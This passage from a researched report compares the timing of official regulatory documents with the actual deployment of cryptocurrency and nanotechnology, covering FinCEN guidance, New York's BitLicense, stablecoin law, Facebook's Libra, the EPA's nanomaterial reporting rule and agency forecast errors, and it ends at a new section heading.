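| Business use of blockchains | Value of funds that hold US government debt and record their shares on a blockchain | Under $10 billion in late 2025 |

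None of these measures is precise. Gallup put ownership at 14 percent in 2025, but the two surveys ask different questions of different samples, so one year's growth probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Trading totals are less reliable because exchanges can inflate their own. In 2019 the investment firm Bitwise told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that about 95 percent of reported bitcoin trading was fake or had no economic purpose.

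Payment totals include a lot of automated trading. Visa examined about $2.2 trillion of April 2024 transfers in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a fixed price, and classed only $149 billion as genuine payments.

Business uses of blockchains have disappointed their promoters most often. The shipping company Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens, a blockchain for cargo documents, in 2018 and announced its closure in November 2022. That same month, Australia's main stock exchange abandoned a blockchain replacement for its settlement system after years of work. Holding and trading cryptocurrency are clearly in routine use, as are payments for a small minority, but businesses use blockchains for little outside finance.

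### The first documents, in 2012 and 2013

The European Central Bank's *Virtual Currency Schemes*, one of the first official studies, came out on October 29, 2012, when Bitcoin was almost four years old. According to American Banker's *Bitcoin Likely to Grow, Poses Benefits and Risks*, the bank expected growth because more people were shopping online and because merchants and consumers liked low transaction costs. The bank was right about the growth, but its reasons concerned using bitcoin for payments, and most people who bought it in the following decade were speculating.

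In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued guidance on virtual currency on March 18, 2013, in response to questions from banks, police and other regulators about "an expanding field of financial activity" (FinCEN 2013). The guidance divides people into three groups. Users, who obtain virtual currency to buy things, have no duties under the money-laundering rules. Exchangers, who trade it for other money as a business, are money transmitters and have to register, keep records and report. The same rules apply to administrators, who issue a currency and can withdraw it from circulation.

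Bitcoin has no administrator, and FinCEN treated it, without naming it, as a currency that people can create by their own computing effort. Someone who created coins and spent them was a user, but someone who created coins and sold them for dollars was a money transmitter, which would have put hobbyists who sold their coins in the same class as Western Union. In January 2014 FinCEN ruled that people who created bitcoins for their own benefit weren't money transmitters even if they sold them. This quick correction fits David Collingridge's view that early rules will be tentative.

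In FinCEN's view, the 2013 guidance created no new obligations. It interpreted a 2011 regulation that already covered anyone who moved "value that substitutes for currency". A general law can therefore apply to a technology before any official has written about it, and a search for documents that mention the technology will miss that law.

### New York's license

New York went further and wrote a license specifically for virtual currency firms. Its Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry in 2013, sent subpoenas to companies and held hearings in January 2014. It published a draft that July, and most of the bargaining took place over that version. It released a revision in February 2015 and announced the final "BitLicense" on June 3, 2015. Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Announces Final BitLicense Regulations for Virtual Currency Businesses* (2015) calls it the first comprehensive state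 framework and notes that the final text hardly differed from the February revision.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) describes firms as largely disappointed by how little the department had changed the rule, and Pryor Cashman's *DFS Adopts BitLicense* reports predictions that the license would drive virtual currency businesses out of New York. Some did leave, including Kraken, a San Francisco exchange that stopped serving New Yorkers in August 2015. The rule's first effect was to take away services that New Yorkers already had, so it was not a sign that a technology was coming.

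### Token sales and bitcoin funds

In 2013 software developers began raising money by selling new tokens to the public. The best-known early sale was for The DAO, a kind of investment fund built on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. Token holders were to vote on projects and share the profits. According to JD Supra (2017), The DAO raised about $150 million in May 2016, and a hacker stole about a third of it before it had funded any projects.

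On July 25, 2017, the SEC (2017) reported that The DAO's tokens were securities. It used a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case about orange groves. Under that test, a scheme is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Anyone selling such tokens had to register the sale or qualify for an exemption. The SEC brought no charges and said it meant to caution the industry. Despite this caution, token sales kept growing into early 2018.

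Funds that hold bitcoin and trade on a stock exchange have a very different history, because the SEC had to approve them. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, early bitcoin investors, applied to launch one in July 2013. The SEC turned down every such application for a decade, lost a court case over one of them in August 2023, and approved a group of funds on January 10, 2024. Trading began the next day, and within a year the funds held more than $100 billion. As with small drones, there was demand before regulators gave permission. The SEC's approval was a near-perfect predictor that the funds would launch, but only one day ahead.

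### The European Union's crypto law

The European Commission proposed its Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) on September 24, 2020. According to Digital Policy Alert's *EC proposal on regulation of crypto markets*, member states agreed on a position in November 2021 and reached a deal with the European Parliament in June 2022, and the Parliament voted in April 2023. The stablecoin rules in the European Union's *MiCA regulation* (2023) applied from June 30, 2024, and the rest from December 30, 2024.

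Europeans had been trading bitcoin on Bitstamp, an exchange founded in Slovenia, since 2011. MiCA let firms already in business continue operating for up to 18 months while they applied for authorization, a provision legislators need only when a technology is already in use.

The Commission also proposed rules for a business that did not yet exist. FMA's *Background and Objective*, a page from Austria's financial regulator, lists a "DLT Pilot" in the same package of proposals. The pilot is a regulatory sandbox for companies that trade or settle shares and bonds on a blockchain. It has been the least used of the EU's crypto rules so far. It opened in March 2023, and by mid-2025 regulators had authorized only three companies.

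### Stablecoins and the 2025 law

A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to keep its value equal to something else, usually a dollar. In the simplest version, a customer gives the issuer $100 and gets 100 tokens. The issuer buys short-term government debt with the money and keeps the interest. Whoever ends up with the tokens can return them for $100. Traders use stablecoins to move between cryptocurrencies without going back to a bank, and people in countries with weak currencies use them to save in dollars.

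If holders doubt that a stablecoin's issuer has enough dollars to back its coins, they all try to redeem at once, causing a run. TerraUSD, which relied on a sister token rather than dollars for its value, collapsed within days in May 2022.

The company Tether launched the first large dollar stablecoin in 2014. A group of US regulators published a report on stablecoins in November 2021, and Congress passed the GENIUS Act on stablecoins in July 2025, after heavy lobbying by the industry. By then about $250 billion of the tokens were in circulation.

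The GENIUS Act required final rules by July 18, 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation published the first draft in December 2025 (Payment Expert, 2026), and there were five draft rules by May (Cahill, *Five Rulemakings in Ten Weeks*, 2026). The agencies still missed the deadline (The Block, *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules*, 2026). The Federal Reserve didn't propose its rules until late September (Campbell, *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its final rule on October 21, about three months late, and left the rules on money laundering and sanctions for later (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026).

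Congress guarded against delay, which it hadn't done with drones. The act takes effect 120 days after the regulators finish their rules or 18 months after enactment, whichever comes first (OCC, 2026). The regulators hadn't finished by September 19, 2026, the last day on which finishing could have brought the date forward, so the act takes effect on January 18, 2027. A forecaster could have relied on that date, unlike a deadline for the FAA.

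The gaps between use and official attention vary widely:

| Use | Start of public use | First major official document about it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading bitcoin for dollars | July 2010 | FinCEN guidance, March 2013 | −2 years 8 months |
| Trading bitcoin in the EU | 2011 | European Central Bank study, October 2012 | About −1 year |
| Buying tokens in a public sale | July 2013 | SEC report, July 2017 | −4 years |
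| Using a dollar stablecoin | 2014 | US regulators' report, November 2021 | About −7 years |

The table understates attention to token sales, since the SEC had already warned investors about bitcoin frauds in 2013, but the signs of the numbers are hard to dispute. Regulators took longest to act on stablecoins, perhaps because for years only crypto traders used them. They began to treat stablecoins as urgent when Facebook planned to launch one.

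### Facebook's Libra

Facebook announced Libra on June 18, 2019. Libra was to be a stablecoin, backed by a reserve of several national currencies, that people could send to each other through Facebook's apps. A Swiss association would run it. The House Financial Services Committee (2019) counted 27 members besides Facebook, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Uber and Spotify, and gave the target launch date as early 2020.

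Within a day, Maxine Waters, who chaired that committee, called on Facebook to stop, according to SiliconANGLE's *And the Libra backlash begins* (2019). On July 2 she and other senior Democrats asked the company in writing for a moratorium. They feared a private financial system "too big to fail" and cited Facebook's privacy record. On July 10 Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, said the Fed had set up a working group on Libra. He admitted that digital currencies don't "fit neatly or easily within our regulatory scheme", as Hemmadi (2019) reported.

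The decisive pressure was on Facebook's partners. Two Democratic senators, Sherrod Brown and Brian Schatz, told Visa, Mastercard and Stripe that if they joined, they could expect close scrutiny of all their payment business, not just Libra. By late October those three had left, along with PayPal, eBay and Booking.com, and the project had lost a quarter of its members. *How Regulators Nearly Killed Off Libra* (Smith 2019) covers events up to that point. Steven Mnuchin, the Treasury secretary, took some of the credit for the departures. The G7 published a report opposing the launch of any global stablecoin until its sponsors had dealt with every regulatory concern. The Swiss regulator couldn't say how it would supervise Libra because the Libra Association hadn't yet applied for a license.

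In 2020 the association redesigned the project around coins each tied to a single currency, and renamed it Diem. It moved to the United States in 2021 to focus on a dollar coin. That October, five Democratic senators called on Facebook to shut the project down. On January 31, 2022, the association sold its assets to Silvergate, a California bank. The association's chief executive, Stuart Levey, said that a senior regulator had called Diem the best-designed stablecoin project the government had seen, but that talks with federal regulators had shown it "could not move ahead" (Diem Association, *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey*, 2022).

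David Marcus, who led the project at Facebook, gave his account in 2024, which Ledger Insights quotes. He said he had heard that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen told Powell that letting Diem proceed would be "political suicide", though he wasn't in the room. He also wrote that the Federal Reserve's top lawyer then read a statement to each participating bank, saying that the Fed couldn't stop the launch but wasn't comfortable with it.

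Levey and Marcus both had reason to blame the government for their failure, but Mnuchin, who opposed the project, also said that his warnings had scared partners off. Distrust of Facebook mattered too, since several critics objected to the company more than to the technology. The best evidence comes from less visible competitors, which sold stablecoins throughout and showed that the technology worked and that demand existed. The value of all stablecoins in circulation grew from under $10 billion when Facebook announced Libra to more than $150 billion when Diem closed.

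Libra was a false alarm: it drew early regulatory attention but never launched, partly because of what officials did. They stopped short of a ban or even a draft rule. Letters, speeches and phone calls were enough, because Libra needed banks and card companies that depended on the same regulators for the rest of their business. Tether relied on those companies much less. The July 2019 letter had little legal force, yet it was a better sign of what would happen to Libra than the FAA's statutory deadlines were of drone deployment. Its content mattered, because an investor who only counted official statements about Libra would have concluded that its launch was imminent.

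The episode also influenced later law. Under the GENIUS Act, a large public company whose main business isn't finance can issue a stablecoin only if a committee of senior financial officials agrees unanimously.

### Central bank digital currencies

A central bank digital currency is electronic money that a central bank issues directly, as it issues banknotes. Benoît Cœuré, then on the European Central Bank's board, called Libra a "wake-up call", and research on central bank digital currencies grew quickly after 2019.

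By 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted 137 countries and currency unions that were exploring a central bank digital currency. Only three had fully launched one: the Bahamas in 2020, Nigeria in 2021 and Jamaica in 2022. That is about 2 percent, although some of the others started recently and may still launch. Official documents were a poor guide to deployment here, even though the central banks that wrote them would also issue the currency and did not depend on a company's interest or an outside regulator's approval.

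The digital currencies that launched have not been used much either. Economists at the International Monetary Fund found that a year after Nigeria launched its currency, people used only about 1.5 percent of its digital wallets in an average week. The Bahamian version makes up less than 1 percent of the country's currency in circulation. Most people could already pay by phone or card, and the new currencies offered them little more.

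China's digital yuan is by far the largest central bank digital currency. Officials counted about 3.5 billion transactions by late November 2025, but the Atlantic Council still classed it as a pilot. The European Central Bank aims to issue a digital euro in 2029 if legislators approve. The Federal Reserve published a discussion paper on a digital dollar in January 2022, but President Trump barred federal agencies from creating one in January 2025, so the paper has not been an early sign of deployment so far.

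### Bans, licenses and legal tender

Countries have treated crypto in opposite ways, which allows a rough test of whether the law determines use. The research firm Chainalysis ranks countries by the value of crypto their residents receive, adjusted for population and average income. Its 2022 ranking is useful because China's ban and Nigeria's restrictions were in force that year.

| Country | What the government did | What happened to use |
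|---|---|---|
| China | Barred banks from handling bitcoin in 2013, closed exchanges in 2017, declared all crypto transactions illegal in September 2021 | Tenth in the 2022 ranking |
| Nigeria | Told banks in February 2021 to close crypto traders' accounts; reversed this in December 2023 | 11th in 2022, second in 2023 |
| Japan | Required exchanges to register from April 2017 | Outside the top 20 in 2022 |
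| El Salvador | Made bitcoin legal tender in September 2021 | About 8 percent of people used it in 2024, according to a university survey |

Chainalysis infers where people live from web traffic, and many people in China hide their location, so China's ranking is uncertain. The adjustment for income also favors poorer countries over Japan. But researchers at the University of Cambridge found something similar with different data. China's share of bitcoin mining, the computing work that creates new coins, fell to zero when the government cracked down in the summer of 2021, but recovered to about a fifth by January 2022. Some miners had apparently kept working in secret.

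Nigerians had strong reasons to ignore their central bank. The naira was losing value and dollars were hard to get, so when banks closed cryptocurrency traders' accounts, the traders dealt directly with each other. Japan licensed exchanges after Mt. Gox collapsed in Tokyo in 2014. Licensing protected customers, but Japan had a trusted currency and good banks, so they didn't have the reasons Nigerians had to buy cryptocurrency.

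El Salvador pushed adoption hardest, requiring businesses to accept bitcoin and giving $30 of it to everyone who installed the government's payment app. Economists who surveyed 1,800 households in early 2022 found that most people who installed the app stopped using it once they had spent the bonus. In January 2025 the legislature made acceptance voluntary, as the country had agreed to do in return for a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

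Four countries are too few to settle the question, and bans clearly changed how people traded, even where they didn't stop trading. But use seems to have followed people's need for an alternative currency more closely than it followed the law. In 2021, Nigeria's inflation would have been a better predictor of use than El Salvador's statute.

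## Nanotechnology: reporting rules and the products that reached the market

Like bitcoin, nanotechnology was in use before regulators wrote about it under that name. Sunscreens containing nanoscale particles of titanium dioxide were on sale in the 1990s. In 1999 the FDA decided that the particles were a finer grade of a familiar ingredient, not a new one. The first major official study of nanotechnology, which the British government commissioned, came out in July 2004. Nanotechnology is therefore a miss, with a lead time of very roughly minus ten years. The figure can't be more exact because governments and companies don't agree on which products count.

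### Fine particles and molecular machines

EPA's *Fact Sheet* describes nanoscale materials as substances with structures of about 1 to 100 nanometers. A human hair is at least 80,000 nanometers wide. At the nanoscale, a familiar substance can become stronger, lighter or more reactive, and gold can look red or purple. Reactivity rises because chemical reactions take place at a material's surface, and smaller pieces have more surface for the same volume. Cutting a one-centimeter cube into cubes ten nanometers wide would increase its surface from 6 square centimeters to 600 square meters.

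Manufacturers used nanoscale particles long before anyone spoke of nanotechnology. Bloomberg Law's *Beyond Buckyballs* (2012) gives the examples of clay fillers, the silicon dioxide that stops powdered food from caking, and old medicines containing silver.

The word "nanotechnology" also covered a much more ambitious idea from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). The book described "assemblers", machines that would build objects molecule by molecule and could copy themselves. Around 2000, much of the publicity was about these imagined machines, including fears that they would multiply out of control. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the whole field. Their 2004 report found no evidence that anyone could make self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and it concentrated on particles. It recommended that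 regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, even if the same substance was already in use as larger particles.

Regulators wrote no rules for assemblers, and nobody has built one, so the absence of rules was consistent with the outcome. On this question, official documents were a better guide than the news.

### Definitions and a voluntary program

In July 2007 an FDA task force reported on nanotechnology in the products the agency regulates. It found the agency's powers broadly adequate for drugs but weaker for cosmetics and dietary supplements, and it recommended guidance for companies. The draft guidance followed in June 2011, according to Bloomberg Law, and the final version in June 2014, which is probably why some sources date the guidance to 2014. A later section covers attempts to measure the task force report's effect on nanomedicine.

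Officials had trouble defining what they were regulating. The FDA's draft covered particles up to 1,000 nanometers wide if their size gave them special properties. In October 2011 the European Commission adopted a definition under which a material generally qualifies if at least half of its particles, by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometers. Bloomberg Law points out that a loose enough definition would include powdered sugar, because it dissolves faster than ordinary sugar.

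The Toxic Substances Control Act requires a company to notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical. But the EPA decides whether a chemical is new by its molecules, not by the size of its particles. Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, can count as new, but a nanoscale version of a metal oxide already on the market usually doesn't, so a company could start making it without notifying the agency.

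The EPA began by asking companies to volunteer what they already knew about their nanomaterials, in a notice published on January 28, 2008, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program*. By December 8 of that year, 29 companies or associations had reported on 123 materials, according to *EPA Publishes NMSP Interim Report*, a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The EPA estimated that this was only about 10 percent of the nanomaterials that might be on the market.

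According to the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, companies supplied toxicity data for at most a few percent of materials (*EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety*). The EPA couldn't tell whether participants had reported all their materials or only some. Britain and Australia also relied on voluntary reporting, while Canada planned to make it compulsory (GAO 2010). The British scheme drew about a dozen reports in two years.

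### The reporting rule of 2017

The EPA then planned three sets of binding rules, on new uses, testing and reporting. In early 2012, observers expected the rules in March. The agency published a draft of the reporting rule on April 6, 2015, and the final version on January 12, 2017. It never finished general rules on new uses or testing. In *At last*, a post for the Environmental Defense Fund, Denison and McCormick blame the delay on opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government.

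Opposition continued after the final rule came out. The EPA moved the effective date from May to August 2017 because it hadn't finished its guidance. A joint letter, *Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule* (2017), asked the agency to delay the rule until six months after the guidance appeared, but the EPA kept the August date.

Under EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), a company must report once on each nanoscale material it makes, imports or processes. The report must cover the material's chemical identity, uses, production volume and manufacturing process, how people might be exposed to it, and what the company knows about its effects on health and the environment, but the company doesn't have to run new tests. Companies had a year to report materials already in production, and must normally report a new one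 135 days before they start making it. They don't have to wait for EPA to respond, so the rule is a form of after-the-fact regulation.

The rule covers a material only if its small size gives it a new property and that property is one of the reasons for making it so small. A company that changes a material must report again if the new version is different enough. In the EPA's example, a powder has 50 square meters of surface per gram, and repeated measurements have a standard deviation of 5. A new version could count as a new form if it had more than 85 square meters per gram, which is seven standard deviations higher. Its particle size would also have to change by a similar margin, and the company would have to have altered its process to cause the change.

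The rule's exemptions are broad. They cover companies with annual sales under $11 million, materials that a company had already reported as new chemicals since 2005, pesticides, and anything the FDA regulates. Silver added to socks to kill bacteria can count as a pesticide.

### How many reports came in

EPA (2017) expected 165 manufacturers and 2,186 processors (companies that use the materials to make something else) to send it 3,129 reports in the first three years. The agency has since published two sets of figures on the reports it received.

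| Period | Reports the EPA expected | Reports it received |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 to August 2020 | 3,129 | About 77 |
| September 2020 to August 2023 | 855 | 27 |
| June 2024 to May 2025 | 9 | 1 |

The first figure is the running total of 78 that JD Supra reported for May 2021, minus one that arrived after August 2020. Bergeson and Hutton's *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* (2026) gives a total of 90 for May 2025. That series rose by only about a dozen between 2020 and 2024, fewer than the 27 reports that the EPA counted by August 2023 in its paperwork filings. The two counts may measure different things, such as materials and reports. By either count, the original forecast was too high by a factor of about forty.

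The EPA was slow to correct its forecast. In 2020, after three years of results, its *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)* still assumed 285 reports a year. The agency switched to actual numbers when it renewed that filing in 2024. By then it had heard from 37 companies in total, and it cut its estimate of industry's annual cost from about $3.1 million to $69,280.

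The exemptions probably explain only part of the shortfall, since the agency knew about them when it made the forecast. Most of the missing reports should have come from processors, who buy powders and mixtures from suppliers and may not know how small the particles are. Processors have to make reasonable inquiries but don't have to test anything, and suppliers don't have to tell them much. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Promulgates Final TSCA Reporting and Recordkeeping Rule for Nanoscale Materials* (2017) shows that processors raised this problem before the rule was final. The agency may also have overestimated how many companies used these materials. The reports alone don't show which explanation matters more.

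The advance notices for new chemicals are a better record, because a company can't legally start production without one. The EPA had reviewed over 100 for nanomaterials by early 2012, over 180 by January 2017 and almost 300 by May 2025. The rate stayed at roughly 15 a year. The agency usually allowed production on conditions such as protective equipment for workers and no releases into rivers or lakes, according to Bergeson and Hutton. But the notices don't cover older substances that companies began to make in smaller pieces.

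### France's compulsory register

Since 2013, France has required anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year to declare it annually. The register received about 3,400 declarations in its first year, about 10,400 in its second and more than 14,000 in its third.

France's count is so much higher partly because the same material appears many times. The manufacturer and each professional buyer down the supply chain declare it separately every year. France also counts bulk materials such as carbon black, which has strengthened car tires for about a century, whether or not their small size gives them a new property.

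Declarations probably rose because more companies learned that they had to report. The declared quantity fell from about 500,000 metric tons in the first year to about 400,000 in the second, so the rise isn't evidence that use tripled. In 2020 the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health found that much of the data was too poor to use for judging risks. Still, France's register shows that thousands of companies will report when the duty is broad and annual, which suggests that the EPA's 37 companies are far from the whole American industry.

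Belgium and Denmark set up registers of their own, but the European Union didn't create one. Its main measures build on existing laws. *Securing the Promise of Nanotechnologies* (Breggin, Falkner and colleagues, 2009) describes this approach on both sides of the Atlantic. Since 2013, cosmetics labels in the EU have had to mark nanoscale ingredients with the word "nano". Since 2020, companies that register chemicals under the EU's general chemicals law have had to supply separate information on nanoscale forms.

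### Counting advertised products

The most widely quoted measure of deployment is an inventory of consumer products that the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, at a Washington research center, started in March 2006. It listed about 210 products at first, more than 1,300 by March 10, 2011, and 1,814 in a 2015 update. A Danish database of products on sale in Europe grew from about 1,200 in 2012 to more than 2,200 in 2015.

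These inventories are weak evidence because they count advertising claims. A company that puts "nano" on a face cream gets a listing whether or not the cream contains nanoparticles. When researchers updated the American inventory in 2015, they found that about 70 percent of the listings had too little information to support the claim, and about half didn't say what the nanomaterial was. A company worried about customers' fears can also stop using the word while still using nanoparticles, and a tire maker has no reason to mention carbon black at all. The inventories don't record sales either, so a failed brand of socks counts as much as a best-selling sunscreen.

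Trends in the inventory are hard to interpret for the same reason. Denison and McCormick cite an OECD report that products containing nanomaterials increased fivefold worldwide between 2006 and 2011. The dates and size of that increase closely match those in the American inventory, so the OECD figure is probably not independent evidence. In 2023 a group of US government scientists still considered it difficult to know in detail which nanotechnology products were on the market (Carter, Bjorkland and colleagues, *U.S. federal perspective on critical research issues in nanoEHS*).

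The inventory is good enough to establish that hundreds of companies were openly selling to consumers while the FDA and the EPA were still writing definitions. The EPA's reporting rule came almost 11 years after the inventory opened, and mostly required companies to report on things they already made.

### The trillion-dollar market

In 2001 officials at the US National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would be a $1 trillion market by 2015. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2010) cited a forecast of $2.6 trillion by 2015, and GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) cited one of $3 trillion by 2020. The last two forecasts together imply growth of about 3 percent a year from 2015 to 2020, which would be strange for a booming technology. More likely, the forecasters had become less optimistic and chosen a later date.

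Whether the original forecast came true depends on which sales are counted. Lux Research, a consulting firm, estimated 2014 sales of products containing nanotechnology at about $1.6 trillion. Its method counts the full price of each product, so a $30,000 car with $50 worth of nanoscale coating adds $30,000 to the total. BCC Research, a market research firm that counted nanotechnology products more narrowly, estimated about $26 billion for the same year. The narrower figure is closer to what most people would mean by the nanotechnology market, and by that measure the forecast was far too high.

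Regulators cited these forecasts as a reason to act. An investor who saw a trillion-dollar figure in an official report might have mistaken it for the government's own estimate, although the auditors were only quoting it.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The largest deployment of engineered nanoparticles in medicine came from outside this record. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines carry messenger RNA, a set of genetic instructions, inside fatty particles about 100 nanometers wide. The particles keep the RNA from breaking down quickly and help it enter cells. Americans received more than 600 million doses of the two vaccines between December 2020 and spring 2023.

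The EPA's rule excludes drugs, RNA, lipids and liposomes (hollow spheres of fat), so it didn't apply to the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. The FDA authorized them under its usual emergency powers over medicines. Its December 2020 authorization of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine describes the RNA as packed in "lipid particles" and doesn't use the word nanotechnology to explain the decision. In its June 2020 guidance on COVID-19 vaccines, the agency asked for at least 50 percent efficacy, whatever a vaccine was made of.

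In December 2017 the FDA published draft guidance on drugs that contain nanomaterials, including advice on measuring particle size. It finalized the guidance in April 2022, 16 months after COVID-19 vaccinations began. Vaccine developers may have found the draft useful, but the technology was already well advanced when it came out. The FDA had approved Doxil, a cancer drug inside tiny spheres of fat, in 1995. It approved the first RNA drug in lipid nanoparticles in August 2018, eight months after the draft, but that drug's trials had started years earlier.

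The FDA's 2007 report came 13 years before the vaccines, but it shouldn't count as a prediction of them. It covered everything from sunscreen to medical devices and gave no reason to expect vaccines in particular. The 2018 approval was a much better sign, because it showed that a company could make lipid nanoparticles reliably and that patients could tolerate them.

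## The five records compared, and the technologies the comparison leaves out

Regulators wrote about autonomous vehicles, drones and gene therapy before the public could use them, and about cryptocurrency and nanotechnology afterward. The table uses American dates, except for the first official document on nanotechnology, which was British. Mass use here means use by at least a million Americans.

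| Technology | First official document | First binding rule written for it | First deployment | Mass use | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | May 2013 | March 2022 | October 2020 | Probably 2026 | 7 years 5 months |
| Drones flown within sight | February 2007 | August 2016 | September 2014 | About 2020, counting hobbyists | 7 years 7 months |
| Gene therapy | 1991 | None | August 2017 | Not yet | 26 years |
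| Cryptocurrency | March 2013 | June 2015, in New York only | July 2010 | By 2024 | −2 years 8 months |
| Nanotechnology | July 2004 | January 2017 | 1990s | Probably the 1990s | About −10 years |

The lead time for autonomous vehicles, for example, was seven years and five months, from May 2013 to October 2020. The five lead times average a little under six years, but each differs from that average by more than a year and a half.

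Federal agencies wrote their binding rules after deployment or not at all. The rule for autonomous vehicles came 17 months after Waymo opened in Phoenix, and the rule for small drones came 23 months after the first exemptions. The U.S. Department of Transportation presented its 2016 policy on automated vehicles as proactive, unlike its usual practice of acting after cars go on sale, but it issued nothing binding on the subject until 2021. States moved faster, with Nevada and California adopting binding rules on self-driving cars years before anyone could hire one.

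### How the threshold changes the answer

Every positive lead time is longer if the threshold is mass use. Waymo gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, so a million Americans have probably ridden in its cars by now. That makes the lead time for autonomous vehicles about 13 years instead of seven. Gene therapy hasn't reached a million patients and may never, because it mostly treats rare diseases.

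For cryptocurrency, the sign changes. In 2024, about 8 percent of American adults, more than 20 million people, held or used it. Hardly anyone thinks a million Americans owned bitcoin in March 2013, so by this measure the Treasury was early by between zero and 11 years. Observers who agree on every date could still disagree about whether cryptocurrency was a hit or a miss.

The result for drones depends on whether hobbyists count as users. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, about 1.14 million recreational owners had registered by the end of 2020, and the total was growing by some 12,400 a month, so it probably passed a million around the start of that year, 13 years after the 2007 notice. An easier milestone, reported by Fortune (2017), came by February 2016, when the FAA had registered more drone owners (325,000) than piloted aircraft (320,000). But if hobbyists count, so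 should the people who flew model aircraft for decades before 2007, which would make drones a miss.

The choice of first document matters as much. Counting from the FAA's 1981 advice on model aircraft would make the lead time for commercial drones 33 years, and counting from the 1974 committee on recombinant DNA would make it 43 years for gene therapy. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center traces a definition in the FAA's 2015 draft rule back to the notice of February 13, 2007. That is a reason to start the drone count with that notice, but not a decisive one.

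Only gene therapy and autonomous vehicles stay positive under every reasonable choice. Nanotechnology stays negative unless the count starts with the COVID-19 vaccines.

### Which documents came closest

Where a company needed permission for a particular product or service, that permission was the document closest in time to deployment. The gap was one day for the bitcoin funds but 28 months for Amazon's delivery drones.

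The FAA (2015) published its draft rule for small drones on February 23, 2015, five months after the first exemptions and 18 months before the final rule took effect. The draft came too late to predict the first legal flights, but it was the best available sign of deployment for the thousands of businesses without an exemption. Drones are the only one of the five technologies for which a draft rule was the best sign.

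Waymo needed no permit in Phoenix, so the nearest federal document was a general policy statement from January 2020, nine months before the service opened to everyone. The short gap is little evidence of good timing, because the government had issued four such statements in under four years and a launch around then was likely to follow one of them closely.

Bitcoin began trading publicly and nanoparticle sunscreens went on sale without any earlier regulatory attention beyond general laws that already applied. For the other three technologies, permits are a reliable sign of deployment but come only a few days or months ahead, while general statements come years ahead and are little help in predicting how many years.

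### What regulators forecast

Officials sometimes make numerical forecasts, and the FAA did so for drones almost every year. Garvey and Salerno, in *Seven Million UAS Predicted By 2030*, recall that around 2011 the agency expected 25,000 small drones in US airspace by 2020. Schoffstall (2013) quotes a slightly later forecast of roughly 10,000 commercial drones within five years. The actual figure for 2017 was 110,604, according to Airport Technology.

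| Forecast | What the agency expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, about 2011 | 25,000 small drones in 2020 | 488,000 commercial drones alone | 20 times too low |
| FAA, 2012 | 10,000 commercial drones in about 2017 | 110,604 | 11 times too low |
| FAA, by June 2014 | 7,500 drones within five years | 385,000 commercial drones | 50 times too low |
| FAA, March 2016 | 542,500 commercial drones in 2020 | 488,000 | 11 percent too high |
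| FAA, September 2016 | 1.3 million licensed drone pilots by 2020 | 206,000 | 6 times too high |
| FAA, 2018 | 451,800 commercial drones in 2022 | Passed by the end of 2020 | About two years late |
| FAA, 2020 | 507,000 commercial drones at the end of 2020 | 488,000 | 4 percent too high |
| EPA, 2017 | 3,129 reports on nanomaterials in three years | About 77 | 40 times too high |
| FDA, 2019 | 10 to 20 cell and gene approvals in 2025 | 5 | 2 to 4 times too high |

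The FAA's forecasts improved once it had a register of drones. Its one-year forecasts for 2020 were within 4 percent for commercial drones, hobby drones and pilots. But a one-year forecast is much easier than a five-year one, and the FAA was still badly wrong about pilots in 2016.

The FAA's March 2016 report contained a second commercial forecast, of 2.7 million drone sales in 2020 alone. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, blames the gap between the forecasts on the deep uncertainty that the FAA's rules had created. But both forecasts assumed the same rules, with flights in daylight, within sight, and one pilot per drone. The forecasters must mostly have disagreed about how many businesses would want a drone under those rules, which they could not have learned from any regulation.

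Even with a register, the measure of deployment depends on what one counts. In 2021 the FAA expected 835,000 commercial drones in 2025. Unmanned Airspace quotes the agency's latest figures as 1.07 million registrations since 2016, but only 424,000 still active at the end of 2025. The forecast was 22 percent below the first figure and nearly double the second. The more recent forecast that the fleet would pass a million in 2025 is right only if the fleet includes drones that their owners have scrapped or stopped registering.

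The FAA's forecasters are the people best placed to treat a draft FAA rule as a sign of growth, but they don't include a proposed rule's effects until it becomes final. Their 2026 forecast therefore leaves out the long-range drone rule, although the agency had published the draft a year earlier. The omission follows from this convention and doesn't mean the forecasters think the rule won't be finalized.

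NHTSA never forecast a number of driverless cars. In 2013 the U.S. Department of Transportation said the technology was at an early stage and expected the first phase of its research to take four years, both of which were reasonable. In 2016 NHTSA claimed, much too early, that widespread use was near. Agencies tended to underestimate small drones and overestimate self-driving cars, gene therapy and nanomaterial reporting, so no single correction, such as doubling every official estimate, would have fixed all of these forecasts.

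### Five successes

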